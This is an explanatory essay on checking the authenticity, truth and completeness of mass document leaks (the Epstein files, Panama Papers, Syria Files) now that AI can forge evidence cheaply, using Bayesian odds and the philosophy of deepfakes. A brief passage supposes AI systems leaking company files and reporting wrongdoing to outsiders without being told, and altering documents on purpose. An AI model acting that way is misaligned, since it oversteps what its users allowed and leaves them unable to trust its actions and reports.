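# Verifying mass document releases when AI can forge evidence at scale

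## What has to be checked in a mass release of documents

A mass release is a collection of documents too large for anyone to check one by one. An insider may leak it, hackers may steal it, or a government may publish it because a law requires it. The Panama Papers, the internal files of a Panamanian law firm, reached the public through journalists in 2016. The Epstein files are an official release about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who died in a federal prison in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The US Department of Justice put more than three million pages online at the end of January 2026, bringing the total with earlier batches to nearly 3.5 million. More than 500 lawyers and reviewers worked on the material.

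Anyone who uses such a collection therefore checks a small part and decides from that how far to trust the rest. A collection's size used to be a reason to trust it, since forging thousands of documents that agree with one another was more work than most forgers would take on. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, has made that work easy. How much this weakens the old grounds for trust depends on what one wants to know, because "can we trust these documents?" combines several questions that can have different answers.

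### Authenticity, truth of contents and completeness

A document is authentic if it is what its presenter says it is, meaning that the stated author made it at the stated time. ISO 15489, the international standard for record-keeping, sets three conditions: the record must be what it purports to be, the purported person must have created or sent it, and that person must have done so at the purported time. In *The logic of archival authenticity*, the archivist Julia Kastenhofer remarks that the first condition contains the other two, which seems right. The *authenticity* entry in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary adds freedom from tampering and gives an example of an archivist's test, checking that the ink dates from the same period as the document. The George W. Bush Presidential Library gives a more obvious example of a mismatch, a typed document dated before the typewriter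 was invented.

Whether a document is authentic is a separate question from whether its contents are true. Medieval clergy held some of their lands under spoken grants, or under charters that had since burned in cathedral fires. To protect their rights, they wrote the missing charters themselves and backdated them. In such cases, as Kastenhofer points out, the grant was real even though the charter was forged. In the Epstein files, an authentic document can have false contents, as with a real email to the FBI that makes an invented accusation. The Department of Justice released all the relevant material the public had sent to the FBI, and warned that some of it might be fake or falsely submitted.

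One item in the files shows how easily the two can be confused. In December 2025 the department released a letter signed "J. Epstein" and addressed to Larry Nassar, the former USA Gymnastics doctor in prison for sexual abuse. It called the letter a fake the same day. Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says* (2025) gives the reasons: the handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's, the letter was postmarked in northern Virginia three days after Epstein's death, and the return address lacked the inmate number required on outgoing prison mail. The department attributed the conclusion to the FBI, but the FBI had not announced it by that night, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Epstein files*.

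If the department was right, the sheet of paper is an authentic piece of mail that came back to Epstein's prison in 2019 and ended up in government files, but Epstein did not write it. Whether it counts as authentic therefore depends on whether the check is for a real piece of mail from those files or for a letter written by Epstein.

Completeness is a property of the whole collection, not of individual pages. Here, a release counts as incomplete if someone has removed or selected documents in a way that misleads. For NPR's *Justice Department withheld and removed some Epstein files related to Trump* (2026), reporters followed three sets of serial numbers that officials had stamped on the Epstein documents, and found gaps. By NPR's count, 53 pages of interview reports and notes were in the government's catalogue but missing from the public database. They concerned a woman who had accused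 President Trump of sexually abusing her decades earlier, when she was a minor; Trump denies any wrongdoing related to Epstein. FBI logs listed four interviews with her, but only one was online.

The department said that anything it held back was privileged, a duplicate or part of an ongoing investigation. In March it published 16 pages covering the other three interviews, and said it had found 15 documents that reviewers had wrongly coded as duplicates. NPR's *Justice Department publishes some missing Epstein files related to Trump* (2026) counted 37 pages still missing. A gap in the numbering is good evidence that a page exists, but much weaker evidence of why it is absent, since a clerical error and a deliberate removal leave the same gap. Publication also did not settle whether the accusation was true. The new pages record what the woman told the agents, and NPR found nothing in them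 about how credible investigators thought she was.

### Three ways a release can mislead

In the most ambitious deception, the entire collection is fabricated. In early 2024 a seller on an underground forum offered what looked like the records of almost 50 million customers of the car rental firm Europcar, including names, addresses and bank details. Europcar replied that no breach had occurred and that the addresses in the sample did not exist, and suggested that someone had made the data with a tool such as ChatGPT. TechRadar's *Europcar denies data breach affecting 50 million customers* accepts that the data were fake but doubts that AI was used. That doubt is reasonable, because a simple script can fill a table with invented customers. AI helps a forger more when the documents have to be consistent with one another, as emails, minutes and invoices from the same office do.

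A forger can also slip a few false documents in among genuine ones. This is called a tainted leak when the genuine documents are stolen, but the method also works on an official archive. In 2005 and 2006, Britain's National Archives found 29 forgeries in its own Second World War files. Its catalogue entry for them is titled *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*. Three history books had cited the forgeries. According to The Irish Times' *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, they supported several claims, including one that British agents had murdered the SS chief Heinrich Himmler on Churchill's orders. A historian wrote to the archive with doubts in October 2004, but a limited examination reached no firm conclusion. The forgeries were discovered only after a newspaper offered to pay for laboratory tests the following year. Prosecutors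 decided not to take the case to court.

Kastenhofer explains that archivists rarely have time to describe a collection sheet by sheet, so they presume that a record is authentic because the records around it are. A forged page planted among genuine ones benefits from the same presumption. A forger can also alter a genuine page. In 2011 the US National Archives discovered that someone had changed one digit on an otherwise genuine pardon signed by Abraham Lincoln, turning 14 April 1864 into 14 April 1865. The change made a routine pardon look like one of Lincoln's last acts before his assassination.

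A release can mislead by omission even if every document in it is authentic. In 2012 WikiLeaks released the Syria Files, more than two million emails that hackers had taken from the Syrian government. *WikiLeaks release excludes evidence of €2 billion transfer from Syria to Russia*, by the reporters Dell Cameron and O'Neill, cites sealed US court records containing an October 2011 email from the Central Bank of Syria to a Russian state-owned bank about deposits of more than €2 billion. The hackers had this email, but it was missing from the published archive, which included other messages that the same account received that day. WikiLeaks called the report false speculation and said it had published every Syria file it obtained. Whoever is right, authenticating every email in the archive would not have revealed the deposits.

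### A worry older than generative AI

People feared doctored leaks well before ChatGPT. In September 2016 the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016), in *How Long Until Hackers Start Faking Leaked Documents?*, discussed a series of hacks in which the attackers had published the secrets of organisations including the Democratic National Committee, Sony and the law firm behind the Panama Papers. Schneier wrote that the documents were real in every case, and asked what would happen once hackers began altering documents before publishing them.

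Schneier thought that forging thousands of documents was "difficult to pull off" but that adding one forgery to a real cache was much easier. A state that anonymously published another country's diplomatic cables could add outrageous remarks about a third country. Someone who dumped the email of thousands of people could rewrite the messages of one friend or former lover. The victim would have to persuade the press that, for example, a salary list was correct except for one entry, and Schneier did not think anyone would believe it. Major newspapers had some protection because they consulted experts and could press governments they had long dealt with to confirm a document, but many leaks never pass through such a newspaper.

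In late 2011, a leading member of the group that hacked the Syrian networks suggested in a chat that it would be "so funny" to change some details in the emails before sending them to WikiLeaks. Cameron and O'Neill found no evidence that the group did so, and took the remark as a joke.

AI has made it easy to forge thousands of documents. It has had much less effect on the other half of Schneier's comparison, because planting a single forgery was already easy in 2016.

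### The vocabulary of checking

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. An investigator who computes a file's hash on collecting it, and gets the same hash a year later, can show that nobody altered the file in between. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a guide to online investigations from the UN human rights office, therefore tells investigators to add a hash at the point of collection. A matching hash doesn't show whether the file was forged or altered before then, because a forgery hashed on arrival will also match its hash.

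A digital signature ties a document to a key. The signer has two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one given out. Typically, software computes a hash of the document and transforms it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that this private key made the signature and that the document has not changed since. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists non-repudiation as a service, meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. All of this assumes that the signer has kept the private key secret and that the public key really belongs to the person whose name is on it.

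Metadata are data about a file, such as its creator, its creation date, its later modifications or where a photograph was taken. NPR compared the original Epstein release with the metadata of the files online some weeks later and found that the department had taken down one interview report and put it back on 19 February. But metadata are also easy to edit, as Schneier noted of creation dates.

According to NIST's *chain of custody* entry, a chain of custody records each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each transfer, and its purpose. Provenance is broader and also covers where a document came from and who has changed it. Custody records placed the Nassar letter in the prison's mail room at a particular date and time, Fox 2 Detroit reported, but that doesn't show who wrote it.

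Corroboration is agreement between a document and a source that the document's maker could not have controlled or copied. That source is often a reference record, such as a company register. People forget the condition about control. Between 1986 and 1996 the British con man John Drewe sold hundreds of paintings forged by an accomplice, John Myatt. Art buyers check a picture's history of ownership, so Drewe forged invoices and letters and placed them in the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum, as Kastenhofer recounts. A buyer who looked up a painting there would find matching records, because Drewe had supplied both the painting and the records.

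### Authentication, verification and transparency

Newsrooms divide up the work in their own way. In July 2026, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of a workshop with journalists and technologists. The report separates three activities that are often all called fact-checking.

Authentication confirms that an item is real. It can be compared to the standard in Rule 901 of US evidence law, which requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is "what the proponent claims it is". Verification confirms the facts by comparing sources. Transparency means showing the audience how the reporting was done and whose interests lay behind it, for instance by linking to the source documents or including a note on method.

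The paper's example is a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. To authenticate it, an investigator establishes that a camera took the picture and that software did not generate it. This does not show whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile or fell there on the day in question, so the reporters consulted weapons experts about both. Felix Chen, a co-author, writes in a companion post that neither check can substitute for the other.

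Authentication tests whether a document is authentic, and verification tests whether its contents are true. Transparency lets outsiders see those tests and perhaps repeat them. The scheme has no separate category for completeness, which is a real gap for a mass release, where pages can be missing. Completeness may have been left out because the discussion relies so heavily on single photographs.

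Professions also use these words differently. OHCHR uses "verification" to mean examining source, file and content together, which covers much of what CITP calls authentication. OHCHR's guide also uses "authenticity" in a narrow archival sense, to mean that an item has not changed since an investigator collected it, and warns in a note that lawyers use the word differently.

### Four roles for AI

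AI can enter this picture as forger, checker, releaser or subject, and a single case may involve more than one of these.

AI can forge both documents and the evidence used to check them. In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) mention working websites, plausible domain histories and invented organisational records, all produced at minimal cost. Drewe also forged supporting evidence, but he had to visit archives to do it. AI forgery also creates what is called the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that machines can forge documents, a person embarrassed by a genuine document can easily claim that a machine made it.

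Checkers can use AI to search a collection for patterns, as many news organisations did with the Epstein files. Other tools estimate whether AI produced an item. In July 2026 a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online, and detection tools identified it by an invisible watermark, a pattern that some AI generators put in their output. A few days later McConnell's office released a real photograph. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that none of the tools could prove it was genuine.

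The releaser may be an AI system, since one that works inside a company may have access to its files and the means to send them out. If it reports suspected wrongdoing to someone other than its user without being told to, that is AI whistleblowing. A journalist would ordinarily ask a source how they got the documents and what they left out. An AI system can answer these questions fluently, but its answers are more generated text that needs to be checked. The system may also have written or altered some of the documents itself, by mistake or on purpose.

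Finally, the documents can be about an AI system, such as logs of what it did, transcripts of its conversations, or records of its reasoning during a test. Signs that the text is machine-written don't help identify a forgery here, because a genuine transcript of an AI system's words is machine-written too. The best record to check against is often the original log on the servers of the company that ran the system, but that company may have the most to lose from the release.

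## Theory: why size and detail once counted as proof, and what cheap forgery changes

The old reason for trusting a large, detailed leak was that few forgers could have produced one. This is an argument about probability, so we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how strong it was and how much of it still holds now that forgery is easy.

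### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If the odds that a file is genuine are 1 to 4, there is one chance that it is genuine for every four that it is forged, which is a probability of 20%. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the file is genuine, divided by its probability if the file is forged. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the file is genuine.

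In an example with invented figures, a stranger sends a reporter a file of several hundred emails and memos, and the reporter puts the odds that it is genuine at 1 to 4. The file is detailed, and its names, dates and job titles agree across documents. A genuine file would look like this 90% of the time (real offices sometimes misdate letters and lose attachments), and a forged one only 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds rise to 90 to 4, a probability of about 96%. The reporter began by thinking the file was probably forged and is now nearly convinced it is genuine, without having checked anything outside it.

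If the forger has software that produces a coherent file 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, so the same coherence that was almost decisive before now raises the probability only from 20% to about 27%.

A modest improvement in care can raise a forger's chance of producing a file with no contradictions from about 1% to about 60%. Suppose the file has 500 points at which one document could contradict another, and the forger gets each point right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of no contradictions is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the forger gets each point right 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 61%. The less careful forger would also have had about a 60% chance with a thin file that had only 50 such points, which is why a thick file used to be much better evidence than a thin one.

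Size still has some value on these assumptions. In a collection with 5,000 such points, even the better forger would succeed only 0.7% of the time. But the forger can run the software over the finished collection and repair the contradictions it finds before anyone else sees them. Any that remain help the reporter only if somebody notices them.

### Cheap forgery also lowers the starting odds

The example kept the starting odds that a file is genuine at 1 to 4, which is too high if forgery is easy, because more people will try it. If newsrooms receive the same number of genuine files as before but ten times as many forged ones, the starting odds fall to 1 to 40. A coherent file then has less than a 4% chance of being genuine.

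Counting the forgeries in circulation is only one way to set the starting odds. *Real Fakes*, by the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2022), compares three views of what makes fakes a threat to knowledge. The first, that the threat comes from fakes that actually exist, leaves out a case in which a politician's opponents were about to fake a video and cancelled the plan only because a real one turned up. The second is that the mere ability to make fakes is enough. But film studios could produce convincing false footage long before deepfakes (realistic videos of things that never happened, made with machine-learning software), and people went on learning from video.

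Harris prefers a third view, on which the threat depends on how prone an environment is to contain convincing fakes, and so on both people's ability to make them and their reasons for doing so. If everyone had perfect forgery software but no wish to deceive, there would be little to worry about. When forgery takes less money and effort, the threat grows because more people have a good enough reason to forge. The view also explains why a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician saying a platitude, since hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude.

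Harris's account applies well to documents. It implies that files in the same collection can warrant different starting probabilities. A memo in which a minister orders a cover-up should start with a lower probability than a canteen rota from the same server.

### A match with a record the forger could not see

Suppose the coherent file, which has a 27% chance of being genuine, includes a memo that mentions a payment. The reporter obtains the bank's unpublished record, which a forger could not have seen, and the date and amount match. If a genuine memo would match 90% of the time and a forger's guess 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 45. The odds that the file is genuine rise from 1.5:4 to 67.5:4, which is a probability of about 94%.

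One match with an outside record therefore restores almost all the confidence lost to easy forgery, because a forger can't use software that writes convincing memos to find out what is in a ledger they have never seen. If the reporter is working amid a flood of fakes, with starting odds of 1 to 40, the same two pieces of evidence raise the probability that the documents are genuine to only 63%. A match with a second hidden record of equal strength would raise it to about 99%.

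The 2% figure suits only details that are hard to guess. It should be higher for a round sum paid on the last day of the month. A match with a public company register may be almost no evidence that a document is genuine, because a competent forger looks up the directors' names first. Forged documents then match about as often as genuine ones, and the ratio is close to 1. A mismatch is still useful, since it exposes careless forgers.

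### When checks are not independent

The reporter can multiply the ratios of two checks only if the checks are independent. Among forged files, and separately among genuine ones, files that pass the first check must be no more likely than the others to pass the second. Two independent matches with a ratio of 45 each have a combined ratio of 2,025, which would raise the 27% to 99.9%.

But the forger may have got the first payment right by breaking into the bank's computers. They would then get the second right about as often as a genuine memo would, so the second match has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio stays at 45 and the probability at 94%. The reporter who multiplied the ratios was wrong to treat the two matches as independent.

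Forgers can create this problem deliberately by fabricating reference records. Suppose a leaked contract names a consultancy. The reporter finds the consultancy's website, which lists the person who signed. Someone at the telephone number on the site remembers the deal, and an expert listed in a trade directory says the terms look normal. If one forger built the site, answered the telephone and invented both the expert and the directory, none of these four apparent confirmations counts. Schellmann and colleagues raise the same difficulty about interviews, asking how a reporter can be confident that the person on a video call is who they say they are. In their view, establishing one fact increasingly requires establishing the facts it rests on.

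A reporter will seldom know for certain whether a forger could see or write a given record, but even a small chance matters. The table starts with the coherent file at 27% and adds one match with an outside record. The assumed match rates, also invented, are 90% for a forger who could see or write the record and 2% for one who could not.

| Chance that a forger controlled the record | Likelihood ratio of a match | Probability that the file is genuine |
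|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 94% |
| 1% | 31 | 92% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 76% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 42% |
| 100% | 1 | 27% |

If there is a 10% chance that the forger controlled the record, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many digits agree. Beyond a certain point a more exact match adds nothing, and the reporter does better to ask who created the record, when, and whether the reporter found it without the source's help. This is why a telephone number from an old printed directory is better than the one on the consultancy's website.

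### Random samples and the files that matter

People who cannot read every file often check a random sample. This works well against a wholly fabricated collection. Even if only half the files are forged, ten random files will include at least one forgery 99.9% of the time. That figure assumes the examiner recognises every forgery, which is optimistic given the test results for people and detection software discussed later.

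A random sample will probably miss forgeries if only a few are planted. Suppose there are ten in a million files and an investigator checks 1,000 at random. Each forgery has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about 1%. The investigator would have to check about 67,000 files for an even chance, and about 259,000 for a 95% chance. A clean sample of 1,000 doesn't rule out larger numbers of forgeries either. Even if the collection held 3,000, such a sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

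Checking the files on which the story rests is usually better than checking a random sample. A forger who plants a document wants someone to read it, so forgeries tend to be among the most striking files. The forgeries in Britain's National Archives supported claims such as the murder of Himmler on Churchill's orders. Suppose 50 of the million files are sensational enough to lead a news story, and all ten forgeries are among them. A file picked at random from the whole collection has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being forged, but one picked from those 50 has a 1 in 5 chance. Checking all 50 would take far less work than checking the random sample and would find every forgery.

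The reporter learns little about the other 999,950 files this way, but that is often acceptable. If the story is that a company made 40,000 payments to officials over ten years, a handful of planted invoices will hardly change the total, and a random sample is a sensible test of the data's general quality. Neither method reveals what someone removed before the release.

One philosophical objection to relying on the low overall rate of forgery comes from lotteries. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million has excellent grounds for expecting to lose, but many philosophers deny that this person knows, before the draw, that the ticket will lose. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies this to video using the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's theory that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been wrong, even when error is improbable. It argues that Pritchard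 cannot answer the problem of deepfakes by saying that people are unlikely to encounter a convincing one, because his theory avoids probabilities specifically to deal with lottery cases.

A reporter who publishes an unchecked file from a mostly genuine archive is in a similar position to the ticket holder. But if the file is dramatic, the reporter does not need to resolve the philosophical question, because the archive's low overall rate of forgery is the wrong figure to use for that file.

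### How much information a document carries

Most philosophical work on cheap forgery concerns video and sound. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to their viewers. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more probable when the event has happened than when it has not. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Deepfakes make it more probable that a video of a politician taking a bribe will appear when no bribe was taken, so even a genuine video becomes weaker evidence.

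Fallis compares this to the way some harmless king snakes have colouring very similar to that of venomous coral snakes. As Harris explains the analogy, the more king snakes there are in an area, the less a predator can learn from the colouring about whether a snake is dangerous.

In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis predicted that once fakes were cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing". The article attributes people's trust in recordings partly to the time and money needed to fake them.

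The same reasoning applies to documents, but a single typed page was weaker evidence to begin with, because anyone with a typewriter could forge a memo. It was already close to a drawing in this sense, so AI forgery makes it only slightly less informative. The greater loss is in the agreement among thousands of pages, which used to carry a great deal of information.

Some replies hold that the loss is small. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares 2022) uses a richer model of animal signalling to argue that deepfakes may well produce more false positives (fakes that pass as real), but that the threat "might still be negligible". In the worked example, the size of the loss depends on how often forgers succeed. If their success rate rises from 1% to 2%, the probability that the reporter's file is genuine falls only from 96% to 92%, but if it rises to 60%, the probability falls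 to 27%. Deciding which case is closer to the truth requires measuring how often forgeries pass, because the theory of information doesn't provide that rate.

The loss also depends on the audience. Harris notes that a snake's colouring may still be informative to a specialist who can tell the two species apart. Similarly, a clerk who filled in a bank's internal forms for twenty years may spot a forgery that would fool a reporter.

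Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputed Fallis's conclusions and argued that deepfake technology was not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. This position was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now. Even then, the argument would have applied less to documents, because a forged memo does not have to reproduce a famous face or voice.

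### Documents as a check on what people say

The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing genuine recordings. Rini argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, which to philosophers means anything people learn because someone tells them. Recordings correct particular falsehoods. For example, a tape from June 1972 showed, after months of denials, that President Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. Recordings also give people a reason to be careful about what they say, because they know one may exist, and Rini considers this effect more important.

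The backstop weakens when a public figure can plausibly call a damaging tape a fake. Rini expects people to conclude, after a series of such disputes, that no recording settles anything. Careless or dishonest speakers would then have less to fear from being recorded, and strangers' words would deserve less trust.

This rests on Rini's claim that a painting is like testimony, because one has to trust the painter, whereas a photograph normally has an authority closer to that of seeing for oneself. Rini, who had visited a temple at Agrigento in Sicily, once saw a nineteenth-century painting of it and felt that something was wrong. A photograph showed that the painter had used an impossible angle. Rini fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to the status of paintings. People could then no longer use recordings to correct testimony, because recordings would just be more testimony.

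Documents never had this status to lose. Someone who reads the minutes of a meeting, unlike someone who watches it, has to trust whoever took them. But leaked documents do have the two effects Rini describes. An internal email can show that a public denial was false, and an official who expects email to leak has a reason not to lie about its contents. The second effect is probably weaker for documents than for recordings, because the official can also stop putting things in writing.

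Rini considers the objection that people coped with Photoshop and will cope with faked video too, and gives four reasons to doubt it. Two of them, the psychological pull of moving pictures and the use of video to check photographs, have no obvious counterpart for documents. The other two apply at least as strongly to text.

Software can now produce corroboration on demand. In 2016 Corey Lewandowski, then Donald Trump's campaign manager, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured the incident. Journalists then found two videos of it from different angles. The videos were convincing partly because nobody believed a forger could make footage so quickly to fit a new dispute. Similarly, a newsroom that doubted a memo could ask its source for the reply to it, and had some reason for confidence if a suitable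 one arrived the next morning. Today a quick, perfectly fitting reply is weak evidence, and the newsroom should look for the reply in the files of someone its source does not control.

The other reason is flooding. Someone who wants to discredit a real archive can publish several false versions until readers give up trying to tell which is real. In Bayesian terms, this lowers the prior odds that any version is genuine, which harms the real release even if nobody believes any of the fakes.

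Rini also considers whether people should never have trusted recordings so much. Even if so, Rini argues, the change will be painful, because nobody alive in the developed world remembers life before recordings. Documents are in a better position because people have forged charters since the Middle Ages, and archivists and courts have had centuries of practice in questioning their authenticity. But they developed their methods for one document at a time, and those methods do not automatically extend to three million pages.

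### Trust as a social practice

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that alarm about deepfakes rests on a mistaken picture of why people trusted recordings. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, built and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Drawing on the philosophers Sanford Goldberg and Dominic Lopes, Habgood-Coote thinks photographs and videos work the same way. They are trustworthy when the people who make and publish them follow suitable norms and face consequences for breaking them. On this view, recordings were never a pure kind of evidence, and deepfakes make an already imperfect practice somewhat worse.

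History supports much of this. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of people with supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could ever again trust the accuracy of a photograph. Two years later the Paris photographer Eugène Appert faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He posed actors, pasted the heads of real Communards onto their bodies and labelled the pictures with dates and names. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked photographs.

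News photography regained trust because professional standards changed, not because cameras became harder to misuse. Habgood-Coote cites the historian Andie Tucher's finding that reporters, and later press photographers, came to define themselves by their commitment to facts and turned "fake" into an insult. According to Lopes, trust later survived Photoshop for the same reason, since professionals who alter news pictures get punished.

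Habgood-Coote cited clumsy deepfakes from 2022, such as one in which President Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck, as a sign of how hard convincing fakes were to make. That part of the case is now out of date. In July 2026, Schellmann and colleagues wrote that AI can generate almost anything, including documents and entire websites. But the argument about social norms doesn't depend on the fakes being bad, so it needs a separate answer.

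That argument is partly right for documents. Trust in a land register or a court archive depends on the people who keep it. But norms work because people who break them are punished, as when a press photographer loses a career for doctoring a picture. A mass release often comes from someone nobody can identify, who may lose nothing by doctoring the documents. The norms that matter must therefore apply to the people who receive and publish the documents, whose names are known. Harris suggests that individuals can protect themselves by getting their information through channels they already trust. This helps readers, but the newspaper they trust still has to judge whether an anonymous source's files are genuine.

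The difficulty of forgery and social practice are also less separate than Habgood-Coote's account implies. Schellmann and colleagues observe that journalism never clearly defined an authoritative source, and that the category stayed stable in practice because fabrication was difficult. If so, some of the norms journalists now rely on worked because few people had the means to defeat them.

Habgood-Coote's most useful reply to Rini, made in a footnote, is that society may never have had one firm backstop and may instead test its sources against one another. If so, recordings could lose their special authority without disaster. A careful reporter handles a leak in much the same way, comparing emails with bank records and both with the memories of former employees. This works if the sources are independent, but they aren't if one anonymous forger wrote the emails, built the bank's website and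 posed as the former employees. The reply therefore holds for a particular release only if the reporter can still find a few records that such a forger could neither see nor change.

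## How consortia and reporters verified large leaks

In most of the well-documented leaks of the past decade, reporters found, sometimes by luck, at least one record that a forger could not easily have seen or changed. They also used checks that worked mainly because forgery took so much labour, and AI has weakened those checks.

### The Panama Papers and an older set of files

In early 2015 someone using the name John Doe offered the internal records of the law firm Mossack Fonseca to Bastian Obermayer, a reporter at the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The source asked for no money, but insisted on encryption and refused to meet, so the newspaper knew very little about where the records came from. "We don't know how this source came upon the information," its co-editor Wolfgang Krach told Reuters after publication, in a report that Malaysiakini carried.

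Obermayer took the files to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a nonprofit network based in Washington. He and ICIJ's director, Gerard Ryle, already had about a million Mossack Fonseca documents from an earlier source. According to ICIJ's *The story that rocked the world*, they knew the new records were genuine because Ryle travelled to Munich and spent hours with the Süddeutsche team checking that the two sets matched. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaked documents reveal offshore accounts of the wealthy and powerful, report says*, Obermayer told the Associated Press that the partners had used an earlier cache obtained by German authorities. The two accounts may refer to the same documents.

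An email that appears in both sets with the same wording, recipients and time is very strong evidence of authenticity, because a forger who had never seen the older set could not have reproduced it. The firm's filing system probably made such comparisons easier. According to Press Gazette's *Panama Papers*, the firm kept a folder of emails, contracts and scans for each shell company (a company that exists mainly on paper). A checker could pick a company from the older set and open its folder in the new one.

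A forger would have needed the older files to pass this test. AI does not supply them, but it makes them much more useful to anyone who has them. In 2015, a forger with the older files could have copied a million genuine documents but would still have had to write the other ten million. Today a language model could write those in the firm's style, using its real clients and file numbers, and the archive would pass the comparison even though most of it was forged. The test therefore depends on the older set staying secret, and it covers only the documents that appear in both sets.

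Journalists have a reason not to publish everything, because forgers can copy from an archive once it is online. ICIJ released the names of more than 214,000 offshore companies and the people connected to them but held back the files themselves, explaining that parts of the data were private and of no public interest. Reporters can still use the unpublished files as a hidden reference to check the next leak about the same people. But holding files back also prevents outsiders from repeating the checks.

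### Registers, court rulings and witnesses

Obermayer told the Associated Press that the newspaper and its partners had also compared the data with public registers, court rulings and witness testimony. *Under Scrutiny*, from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative newsrooms, adds property records and financial disclosures to the list.

Public registers are the weakest of these checks, because a forger can read them and now use AI to write plausible correspondence for each company listed. A register that omits a company's owner also can't confirm who the owner is, and the news in the Panama Papers was largely about secret owners.

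Software that compares names in bulk has the same weakness. According to OCCRP, its Aleph platform lets reporters match the names in a leak against public records, court records and earlier leaks, and reporters then confirm the matches by hand. This is a good way to find stories, but a match with a published sanctions list does little to authenticate a document.

Court rulings can be better evidence if they are hard to find, and better still if they are issued after reporters receive the files, because a forger cannot copy details from a judgment that does not yet exist. If reporters record the files' hashes on receipt, and a court later establishes a payment that one of the files describes, a forger would have had to guess the payment or know about it from the inside. AI can improve the guess, but the exact date and amount would still be hard to get right.

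Witnesses vary greatly in how much they help authenticate a leak. Frederik Obermaier, Obermayer's colleague, went to Panama to look for Leticia Montoya, whom the files named as a director of thousands of companies, and found a tiny house in a poor neighbourhood. According to ICIJ, Montoya told him by telephone that she did not know what the companies did or who owned them, and referred him to Mossack Fonseca. Her answer fits the files well, but it would also fit a forgery whose author had found her name in a company register. The visit therefore probably did more to explain how the firm worked than to authenticate its papers.

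The Scam Empire investigation of March 2025, by OCCRP, Swedish Television and other partners, used 1.9 terabytes of files from two groups of call centres that sold fake investments. Reporters contacted more than 200 people whom the data listed as having paid and asked about their experiences. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*, 166 clients of one operation and 40 of the other said they had been scammed, and 76 victims said they had gone to the police.

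To pass this test, a forger would have needed a list of real victims, because AI can't make 206 strangers remember losing money. But a forger could use AI to answer the phone, so a reporter who calls only the numbers given in the leak might speak to 206 AI impersonators. Reporters can address this by finding some of the people through another source, meeting a few in person, or asking for their bank statements.

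The victims could confirm their payments but not the internal chats in which, according to Qurium, staff called themselves scammers and mocked their clients. Someone with a genuine customer list could have invented the chats. For the Georgian operation, the reporters also had more than 20,000 hours of recorded calls. These would have been very laborious to fake a few years earlier, but voice cloning has made it easier. A victim who remembers a particular call can still say whether the recording is accurate.

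### What local teams add

More than 100 media organisations worked on the Panama Papers, in 25 languages and nearly 80 countries. This reach helped, for example, when ICIJ's staff found the name of Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, early on but needed someone who knew the country. Swedish partners recommended Johannes Kr. Kristjansson, a television reporter, who went through thousands of bankruptcy records as well as parliamentary and corporate ones.

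Gunnlaugsson had co-owned Wintris, a company in the British Virgin Islands, and did not disclose his stake on entering parliament in 2009. His wife bought his half for one dollar before the year was out.

The missing disclosure was central to the story, but it did not authenticate the files, because parliament's records would also have omitted Wintris if a forger had invented it. When asked about Wintris in a filmed interview, the prime minister insisted that its affairs were above board and then broke off the interview. His answer was better evidence that the files were authentic, because he could hardly have said that about a company that did not exist.

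Local reporters can help authenticate a leak when they know where else a real company would have left traces. A forger has to match all those records without knowing which ones a reporter in Reykjavik will check. AI makes part of this easier because it can read online registers in any language, so the forger no longer needs an Icelandic speaker. It doesn't help the forger match a bankruptcy file that exists only on paper, or what a former banker remembers. OCCRP also relied on local teams for Scam Empire, and says six reporters from three Georgian newsrooms worked through the Georgian files.

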